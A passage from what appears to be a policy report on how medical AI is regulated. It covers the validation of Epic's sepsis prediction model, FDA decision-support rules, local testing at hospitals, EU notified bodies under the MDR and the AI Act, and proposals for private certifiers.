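A model can score well by using signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, but those doctors don't need a warning. The first version of Epic's model, for example, used antibiotic orders as an input.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how another Michigan team measured this effect on 77,000 hospitalised adults. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the team used predictions from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

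*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the model at two county emergency departments in Texas. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

A premarket reviewer might have found this flaw by asking when each input enters the record. Instead, university researchers found it years after hospitals began using the model, mostly because they happened to work at hospitals with the data and statisticians needed to check it.

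### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a large set of decision trees instead of the fixed formula. Each health system can retrain the model on its own past patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. It outperformed the old version at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It also kept most of its accuracy when the team counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

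The sites still differed considerably. In the table, the third column gives the score at which an alarm would catch 60% of cases.

| Health system | Area under the curve | Score needed to catch 60% | Share of alerts that were right | Sepsis cases without a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
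| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have faced many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. A single national threshold would therefore have worked badly for at least one of them.

The last column covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and did not yet have the blood count that the model needs for a reliable score. The researchers excluded them. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining cases is only 42% of all cases, though no model could have given the excluded patients much warning.

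The four sites were already using the new version's alerts during the test. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which form part of the definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test that avoided this problem. The model scored 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, but clinicians never saw the scores.

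The model's area under the curve was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the team used. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, it caught 82% of cases under the definition used in training. It also flagged a fifth of all visits, and only 11% of those alerts were right. When the team counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a lactate test, an early step in checking for sepsis, the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

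None of this shows whether patients do better. Dutta and colleagues know of one study suggesting that they do. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. But the study compared periods before and after the change and identified patients from billing codes, so the odds may have fallen because staff who were looking harder for sepsis recorded more mild cases.

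In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used the original version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. The FDA could not have recalled the original in the usual way without first treating it as a device.

### A sepsis tool that went through review

The FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, through the De Novo route in April 2024. The software combines up to 22 measurements, including two blood markers of inflammation, and places the patient in one of four groups based on their risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours. It is intended only for adults in hospital whom a doctor already suspects of having an infection.

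Bhargava and colleagues published its development and validation in 2024. In an external group of 698 patients, the area under the curve was 0.81. The new Epic model's 0.89 is not directly comparable, because that model scores everyone, including people with sprained ankles, who are easy to rank below a septic patient. When Dutta and colleagues looked only at patients admitted through the emergency department, the Epic model's figure fell to 0.75.

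So the comparison doesn't show that the reviewed product is more accurate, and a De Novo review does not require proof that patients live longer. The review had other benefits. Prenosis had to specify the product's purpose and intended patients in advance and show the agency its evidence. Later sepsis tools that use the product as a predicate must meet its special controls. As the manufacturer, Prenosis must also report serious failures. Epic took on none of these obligations when it released its model to many more hospitals.

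### Where the law draws the line

According to the FDA, the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excludes decision support software from the definition of a medical device if the software meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions, and the last column of the table below applies that interpretation to a sepsis score.

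| Condition | How the FDA reads it | A typical sepsis score |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Single laboratory results and occasional vital signs are acceptable, but a continuous stream is a pattern | Probably meets it, unless it reads bedside monitors continuously |
| It works with medical information | This includes symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines | Meets it |
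| It supports recommendations to a health professional | The software may inform a decision but not replace or direct the professional's judgement | Arguable |
| The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation | The user needs a plain account of the inputs, methods and evidence, and enough time to consider them | Probably fails, because sepsis is urgent |

Software has to meet all four. The stroke product in the earlier examples fails because it analyses scans. A model that uses only the patient's record is much more likely to escape review, even if its errors are just as dangerous.

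The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device. The agency revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. The FDA had regarded software that gives a single recommendation as too directive. The main change is that it now says it will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. According to the National Law Review, this loosened positions that the FDA had defended a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against the 2022 guidance.

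Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the guidance also accepts some risk scores, though not all, and gives several examples that the FDA would leave alone. One predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA still treats the same software as a device if it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours.

By that logic a sepsis alert remains a device, since it typically gives a few hours' warning. The FDA moved its objection to urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds the overall approach unchanged. Covington also notes that the agency still has not explained which decisions count as "time critical". A vendor could claim that its score only suggests whose chart a nurse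 should read next. The guidance is not binding, and hospitals kept using Epic's original model after the 2022 version had classified sepsis alarms as devices. The gap in coverage therefore comes partly from the law and partly from its enforcement.

### Models that hospitals build or retrain

The four conditions apply to what software does, whoever wrote it, so a hospital's own sepsis alarm could in principle be a device. In practice, the FDA's rules focus on companies that sell products. Its software policy does not treat a licensed practitioner as a manufacturer for writing or altering software solely for use in their own practice, as long as they don't promote it to others. It is much less clear whether this policy covers a group of nine hospitals that runs one model on every patient.

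Retraining a vendor's model makes responsibility even harder to assign. At Mass General Brigham, Epic chose the type of model, its inputs and its training settings. The hospital group matched those inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past visits. If the model performs badly, Epic and the hospitals can dispute whether the data or the design is at fault. A change control plan can cover retraining at each site, but only for a product the FDA has authorised.

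Many hospitals are in this position. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 55% of those with predictive AI used some models they had developed themselves. The researchers suspect that "self-developed" mostly means adapting a commercial model.

### One product, two hundred models

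As with the stroke company's local versions, if 200 hospitals each retrain the same product, there are 200 models to check. For the new Epic model, there are about 95 to check if each organisation trains one version for all its hospitals, and up to 731 if every hospital trains its own.

Some faults can arise at a single site. When Mass General Brigham's records had no entry for oxygen delivery, the team set the model to treat the patient as breathing ordinary air. This is sensible if staff always record oxygen in the expected place. If another hospital recorded it in a field not connected to the model, patients on oxygen would look healthier than they were. Even a thorough check of Epic's design would not show a regulator this fault.

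Retraining probably improves accuracy, as the new version's results suggest, although the four-site study had no site that used the model without retraining. But retraining also moves the work of certification from the vendor to the hospitals, because someone has to check each model every time it is retrained.

### Which hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey of hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, the University of Minnesota reports. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients. MedTech Dive reports that 79% of the hospitals using predictive models got models from the company that supplied their health records system.

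*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the next round of the same survey. The table shows what share of hospitals with predictive AI had checked all or most of their models on local data.

| Hospitals, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
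| Members of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |

The overall rate of accuracy testing rose eight percentage points in a year, but the rate among independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in Nong's study, hospitals with higher profit margins and those that built their own tools tested more often. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. These hospitals probably need local testing most, because their patients are the least likely to resemble those in the vendor's data.

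The situation may be worse than the table suggests. Only about half of the hospitals replied to the survey, and 15% of those with predictive AI did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. The survey also didn't measure the quality of the tests, so Mass General Brigham's silent test of nearly 200,000 visits and a quick look at a few hundred records would both count as an evaluation.

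### What it costs to check one model

In 2017, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University published one of the few full estimates of what it costs a health system to validate a prediction tool and fit it into clinical work. Duke spent $217,138 to do this for a tool that identifies patients at high risk from kidney disease. They calculated that repeating the work at every multihospital system in the country would cost a total of $38.8 million. At Duke's cost, validating and installing one product at 200 hospitals would take about $43 million.

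Checking alone takes less work. In 2022, a Stanford team led by Jonathan Lu reported on a reliability and fairness audit of two models that identified patients who might benefit from a conversation about end-of-life care. The audit took 115 hours of staff time, but these were spread over eight to ten months. A company that updated its product every three months would have replaced the audited version two or three times in that period.

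Neither figure includes monitoring in later years. Richwine and colleagues report that hospitals with predictive AI use it for about five kinds of task on average. At the Stanford rate, a yearly audit of one model per use would take nearly 290 hours, or about two months of one person's time. A large hospital could easily spare the time, but one with 25 beds may not employ anyone who knows how to do the audits.

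Small hospitals also have too few patients. The two critical access hospitals at Mass General Brigham had 102 cases of sepsis between them in five and a half months, or roughly 110 each per year. If a model catches 60% of 110 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 69%. To measure it to within three points, a hospital needs

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.03² ≈ 1,024 cases

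which would take it more than nine years. Money cannot solve this problem, so a small hospital has to borrow evidence from others.

Some small hospitals have begun with oversight instead. Batchelder and Dale (2026) describe an AI committee at North Country Hospital, a critical access hospital in Newport, Vermont, which they say is meant to make adoption safer and more transparent. Such a committee can usefully refuse a poor product or insist on seeing the vendor's evidence, but it can't give the hospital a thousand sepsis cases on which to test a model.

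### Shared laboratories

Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" in the medical journal *JAMA* around the start of 2024. Each laboratory would hold data from many hospitals, test vendors' models on it and publish the results. The Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group of health systems and technology companies, took up the idea and drafted rules for certifying such laboratories.

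A laboratory with data from fifty hospitals could have tested Epic's original model before most hospitals switched it on. It would very likely have found the model's low accuracy. If its data recorded when doctors ordered each test, it might also have found that the warnings came late. This would have been a large improvement for perhaps the cost of a few local validations.

Laboratory testing would be less useful for the new version, because each health system trains a different model from the one the vendor submits. Even a model that never changed would need a local threshold, which ranged from 14 to 37 in the four-site study. A laboratory could help by publishing results for each type of hospital, so that a small rural hospital could look up results from similar ones, but its tests would not catch an oxygen data field that a hospital had connected wrongly.

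Critics also fear that large vendors and famous hospitals would control the laboratories. The coalition's early members included Microsoft, Google and the Mayo Clinic, which all develop health AI. Republican members of Congress raised this conflict of interest with the FDA in 2024, and senior health officials distanced themselves from the coalition in 2025 for similar reasons. A start-up might have to pay a competitor's partner to test its product, and the tests might suit the competitor's kind of model.

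The coalition replies that its membership is open to start-ups and small hospitals, and that its draft rules require laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. But disclosure does not remove a conflict. The coalition's defenders can add, correctly, that large organisations already dominate, because vendors test their own products and rich hospitals do most of the independent checking. The objection would be much weaker if laboratories had to publish their methods and every failed test, and if vendors could not choose which laboratory tested their products.

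### Accreditation, dashboards and shared tests

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the coalition in September 2025. It advises hospitals to assign responsibility for AI, check tools for risk and bias, monitor them in use, and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance applies whether or not the FDA regards a model as a device, so it includes software like Epic's that device rules have missed. It is voluntary, and hospitals would take it much more seriously if the Commission made it a condition of accreditation, but many of the independent hospitals in the survey lack the staff to meet that condition.

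Dashboards are meant to reduce that work. *PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026) describes one that estimates the risk that a company will recall an AI device. In a test on 261 devices, it identified 10 of the 12 recalled devices and wrongly flagged three others. This result may overstate its accuracy. The recalled devices and the rest came from two datasets with different formats, and a language model filled in missing entries, mainly for the recalled devices. The software may have learned to recognise which dataset a device came from. The dashboard also covers only devices on the FDA's list, and its recall forecasts don't measure how well a model works on a hospital's own patients.

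The four-site study of Epic's new version suggests a more practical arrangement. The four health systems used the same definition of sepsis and the same measures, ran the analysis on their own patients' data and shared only the results. A laboratory or vendor could write such a test once for hundreds of hospitals to run after each retraining. The test would also work on local versions of a model, which never reach a central laboratory. Hospitals with too few cases could pool their results with those of similar hospitals, although the average might then hide a fault at just one of them.

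## Private certifiers in Europe: medical device law and the AI Act

To get a medical device approved in the European Union, a company hires a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has authorised to certify products. No central EU agency approves devices. With a certificate, the company can put the CE mark on its product and sell it throughout the EU. Notified bodies charge for their work and can hire more staff when demand rises, so their record helps to show whether a market could supply enough certification for a large number of AI systems.

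### Which software needs a notified body

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into four risk classes. Its Rule 11 covers software.

| Class | Software | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Software that fits none of the classes below | The maker alone |
| IIa | Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | A notified body, which reads a sample of the maker's product files |
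| IIb | The same, where a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery | A notified body, which reads a larger sample |
| III | The same, where a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm | A notified body, which reads every file |

Under the previous rules, most medical software was in class I and needed no outside check. Nearly all diagnostic software is now in class IIa or higher. EU guidance lists software that diagnoses acute strokes from images as an example of class III. The hypothetical stroke product in the earlier examples only reorders a reading list, so its maker could argue for class IIb.

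Hospitals have an exemption for devices they make and use themselves, as long as no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. A company would need a notified body to certify a sepsis model it sells in Europe, but a hospital that built one for its own wards might not.

### What the notified body examines

The stroke company signs a contract with a notified body authorised for its type of device. The body audits the company's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing, updating and monitoring products. It also reads the product's technical file, which covers the intended use, the risks, the software tests and the clinical evidence.

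Sampling saves a lot of work. A company with twenty class IIa products could get its certificate after the notified body had read only a few of the files, and the body would read others over the following years. In the United States, each of the twenty would normally need its own 510(k). However, sampling may leave a fault in an unsampled product unnoticed for years.

After certification, the body audits the company at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. It must also approve changes that could affect a product's safety or performance. Certificates last at most five years.

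Notified bodies set their own fees but must publish them, and rates of several hundred euros an hour are common. As a hypothetical example, a body that charged €400 an hour and spent 200 hours on a first assessment would bill €80,000, roughly three times the FDA's standard fee for a 510(k). The yearly audits would cost extra.

### How long certification takes

The European Commission pays for a regular survey of all notified bodies. On 28 February 2026, there were 53 notified bodies, 52 of them authorised under the MDR, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). By then, they had received 32,898 MDR applications, including 9,724 for changes to existing certificates, and had issued 18,010 certificates.

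The table shows how long the bodies typically take between signing a contract and issuing a new certificate.

| Time to certificate | Quality system only (share of bodies) | Quality system and product (share of bodies) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% | 0% |
| 6–12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13–18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19–24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

Companies also wait for the contract, which takes less than two months in 65% of cases but more than three months in 18%. By comparison, a US 510(k) review for an AI device typically takes less than five months.

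Notified bodies are responsible for only part of the delay. On average, the manufacturer has the file for 58% of the time and the body has it for 42%, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of an earlier round of the survey. If certification takes 16 months, the body has the file for nearly seven of them. Many companies also submit incomplete applications. Only 14 of the 52 bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that more than half of the submissions they receive are complete.

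### Why lawmakers extended the deadlines

The MDR required companies to have their existing devices certified again under stricter rules. It was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed it for a year because of the pandemic. Certificates issued under the old rules were to expire by May 2024.

By March 2023, the certifiers had received about 10,800 applications and issued fewer than 3,000 certificates. Thousands of devices that doctors relied on could have become illegal to sell. That month the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, if the company applied by 26 May 2024. Applications then rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest increase in the survey.

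The gap between applications and certificates peaked at about 18,100 in June 2025 and had fallen to 14,900 by February 2026. The gap is only a rough measure of the backlog, because some companies withdrew their applications, one application can lead to several certificates, and a few bodies changed how they count. The bodies issued about 5,800 certificates in the last year of the survey. At that rate, a gap of 14,900 would take just over two and a half years to close, only a few months before the final deadline.

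### What the AI Act adds for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the rules cover companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess that device. Nearly all diagnostic AI is high-risk under this rule.

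The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training and test data, keep technical documentation, and design the system to record events automatically. It must give users clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and ensure appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the system in use.

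Much of this repeats the MDR. The main additions for the stroke company would be the rules on data, event logs and human oversight. The company would have to check, for example, whether its training scans represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the software, and look for biases that could harm some groups. Few of the FDA's public summaries reported any assessment of bias, so requiring one could be an improvement if notified bodies test compliance properly.

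The company doesn't need a second certificate, because under Article 43(3) of the AI Act the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of its assessment under device law. The notified body does need a second authorisation, however. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and introduced a list of codes for what each body may assess. Some codes cover the product law involved and others cover the technology. Systems that process images have one code, and generative systems, including those built on general-purpose models, have another. A body could therefore be authorised to certify a conventional stroke detector but not one built on a general-purpose model.

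### The separate regime for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have different duties. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

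A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, but one that follows the Code is not. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

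| | High-risk medical system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| What brings it under the rules | Its intended use and risk class | Its general capabilities, with training compute as a proxy |
| What the provider must show | The system is safe and accurate for its intended use | The provider has documented the model and, for the largest models, managed severe risks |
| Who checks | A notified body that the company chooses and pays | The Commission's AI Office |
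| Certificate needed before release | Yes | No |

Under the Act, private bodies therefore assess specialised systems in many small assessments, while one public office oversees the few general models. Neither regime covers the case of a doctor showing a brain scan to an ordinary chatbot, because the chatbot has no declared medical purpose and its provider has no duty to test it on strokes.

If a developer of a general-purpose model also builds a medical device on it, the AI Office supervises the model and national authorities supervise the device. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole authority over many systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, but not over medical devices and other regulated products.

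### Changes planned at the first assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is either a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act, or a change to the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical file for the first assessment.

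This is similar to the American change control plan, but the Act gives much less detail about what a plan must contain. The stroke company could describe its quarterly retraining, its tests and its pass marks in the technical file, and the notified body would assess them with the product. If a later version stays within those limits, the AI Act does not require another assessment.

However, the MDR still applies, and the notified body may have to approve the new version if retraining could affect the product's safety or performance. Article 43(4) therefore saves the stroke company little time unless its notified body also accepts the planned changes under the MDR.

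### When a company adapts a general-purpose model

If the stroke company builds its next product by fine-tuning a general-purpose model, it could take on two sets of duties, one for the model and one for the finished system.

Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text or other data processed. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words), the stroke company would have to fine-tune it on more than 3.3 trillion to cross the threshold. A medical company might realistically use a billion, so very few will ever reach it.

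Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, cite Hacker and Holweg's objection that some techniques alter behaviour substantially with almost no computation. One is knowledge editing, which changes particular facts stored in a model. Afdideh and colleagues add that the AI Act does not define fine-tuning, so companies can't always tell which kind of change they have made.

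The threshold matters less for patients than it might seem, because the stroke company is still the provider of a high-risk system and needs a notified body. Under Article 25, the same applies to anyone who gives an existing AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A hospital that set up a general chatbot to diagnose strokes could become the provider of a medical AI system without training a model.

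These new providers need information that only the original developer has. The Omnibus requires the original provider of a repurposed system to hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, and allow technical access for testing. But the original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers of general chatbots could easily put such a ban in their terms of use.

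A company that builds a model into its product is in a stronger position, because it must have a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and access it needs to comply. Both sides can be fined for breaking this rule. But the terms are negotiated, and a start-up has little bargaining power against a large AI developer.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also postponed the rules for the other group of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

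The main reason was that the supporting work was late. The European Parliament briefing reports that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that approve notified bodies.

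Products already on the market by August 2028 are exempt from the AI requirements until their design changes significantly. The stroke company could avoid the requirements for years by launching early and changing little. The exemption gives companies a reason to postpone redesigns, including ones that would make a product safer.

The law professor Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act too demanding for high-risk systems and the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real", because it mostly bought time. By contrast, BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, criticised the Commission's original proposals as deregulation that would mainly benefit large technology companies.

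Team-NB, the association of medical notified bodies, warns that its members may need a completely new authorisation under the AI Act. It argues that one extra year doesn't make up for the nearly two years in which governments did little to set up the procedure.

The Omnibus temporarily allows bodies already authorised under device law to assess AI requirements if they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for full authorisation by 28 January 2028. According to the law's preamble, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the AI requirements for medical devices begin to apply. A body whose application was still pending in August 2028 might not be able to certify AI devices.

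### The dispute over double regulation

An annex to the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Products covered by Section A laws, including medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements directly. For products covered by Section B laws, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the Commission has to write similar requirements into those laws.

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move medical devices to Section B, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. The European Parliament supported a similar move in its March 2026 amendments to the Omnibus, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. The final Omnibus moved only machinery to Section B.

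The full Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a final version of the device reform, so the AI Act's requirements are still due to apply directly to medical devices. Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee's text largely keeps the Commission's proposal.

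Supporters of the move want to reduce paperwork. The trade publication Medical Device Network reports that the Commission intends to assess AI devices entirely under device law. Companies already complain that this law is slow and unclear. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with it, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*.

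The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, responded to the committee's vote by warning that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It had already objected, in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), to removing medical devices from the Act. Its members earn money from certification and so have an interest in keeping the checks, but the warning may still be right.

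Team-NB sees little difference for developers, because under Section B the same requirements would have moved into device law. For machinery, for example, the Commission must add the AI requirements to the sector's own law by August 2028 and keep protection at a consistent level. Patients would probably lose little if the device reform included an equally firm duty and deadline. Otherwise, AI devices could spend years under rules that barely mention training data.

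The term "double certification" is slightly misleading, because the AI Act already provides for a single assessment. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to identify by August 2027 which AI requirements it can limit where product law protects people at least as well. The remaining duplication is mostly in paperwork and in the authorisation of notified bodies.

### Whether private certifiers can keep up

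Notified bodies expanded quickly at first, according to their own figures. The table is based on running totals from Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) and *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The applications and certificates are those of Team-NB members only, and some of the growth comes from new members joining.

| Year | Notified bodies authorised | New applications | New certificates |
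|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 3,005 | 712 |
| 2022 | 36 | 4,949 | 1,547 |
| 2023 | 42 | 4,924 | 2,434 |
| 2024 | 50 | 6,396 | 4,810 |
| 2025 | 52 | 5,043 | 4,270 |

The number of certificates issued per year rose almost sevenfold between 2021 and 2024, while the number of authorised bodies only doubled. A public agency with a fixed budget might have struggled to grow as fast. The number of certificates fell by 11% in 2025, even though more than 10,000 applications still had no certificate. But the official survey found a modest rise over a similar period, so growth seems to have levelled off.

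It is unclear why certification has been slow. The extended deadlines made it less urgent for companies, and many are slow to answer certifiers' questions. A shortage of qualified assessors is another likely cause, because few people understand both medicine and machine learning, and AI developers can pay them more. Certifiers gave insufficient resources as the reason for only 30 refusals, but a busy certifier can keep a client waiting instead of refusing.

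New AI products alone would not overwhelm this system. Notified bodies issue about 110 certificates each per year, so individually certifying a thousand more AI products a year would take about nine more bodies, and the EU added eight in 2024.

Updates would be harder to absorb. In their first five years under the MDR, notified bodies received 9,724 applications for changes, just under 2,000 a year. If a thousand AI products each had four updates a year that needed approval, that would add 4,000 applications a year, roughly tripling the total. Private certification could probably cope with many systems that rarely change, but for systems that change every few months, it would depend heavily on changes being approved in advance.

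The Commission is also trying to make the bodies more consistent. On 5 May 2026 it adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/977, which changes how they carry out assessments, according to *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, a guide from the consultancy I3CGlobal.

### Regulatory markets

In papers from 2019 and 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious use of private certifiers, which they call "regulatory markets". A government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious errors, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every AI developer in the field would have to hire one of these regulators. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw licences from those that failed.

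EU law prescribes most of the checking procedure, so notified bodies compete mainly on price, speed and reputation. In a regulatory market, certifiers would also compete to design better checks. One might test software on a secret collection of scans, while another might monitor it continuously in hospitals. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to develop such methods themselves.

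The proposal depends on the government being able to measure outcomes. For stroke software, it would need to know how many strokes each product misses in use, which the American adverse event database cannot show. If the government can't tell a strict regulator from a lax one, developers will tend to choose whichever regulator is cheaper or faster, and competition will lower standards.

A related American idea is the independent verification organisation, a private body that a state would license to check AI systems or developers. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted the idea to lawmakers. SB 813, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary scheme of this kind in which developers who passed the checks would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm.

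The main dispute is over rewarding certified developers with legal protection. Supporters argue that developers won't volunteer for serious checks without a reward, and that this one costs the state nothing. Critics reply that injured people would bear the cost, because a certificate could weaken their claims before anyone knew whether the checks worked. Hadfield and Clark's version avoids this problem by making the checks compulsory, but legislators may find that harder to pass.

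### Certifiers paid by the companies they judge

In all these schemes, the developer chooses and pays its certifier. A certifier that fails too many products may lose clients to an easier competitor. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested this by posing as the makers of an invented hip implant with flaws like those of a recalled one. They found staff at notified bodies willing to help them get it certified.

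The best-known failure involved breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its files. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company since 1997 and audited it regularly, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence each time. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

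A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make unannounced visits, test products or examine a company's business records, though they had to act on signs of a problem. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

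The PIP case is evidence that a certifier can follow the rules for years and still miss a simple fraud. TÜV Rheinland's auditors could have seen from PIP's purchase records that it bought far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold, but they had no duty to check those records and little commercial reason to do so. The case is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than people often suggest, since nobody showed that TÜV Rheinland was knowingly lenient with a client.

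The EU tightened its rules in 2013 and again in the MDR. Experts from several countries now take part in assessing each notified body before a member state can authorise it. Notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced, and a lead auditor normally can't stay with the same client for more than three years. A company may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment. It must also disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient body.

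These reforms also reduced capacity. The EU had about 80 medical notified bodies in the early 2010s, but only 18 had qualified under the MDR by the end of 2020, and long queues followed. A government that wants private certifiers to be strict and plentiful should expect to wait several years.

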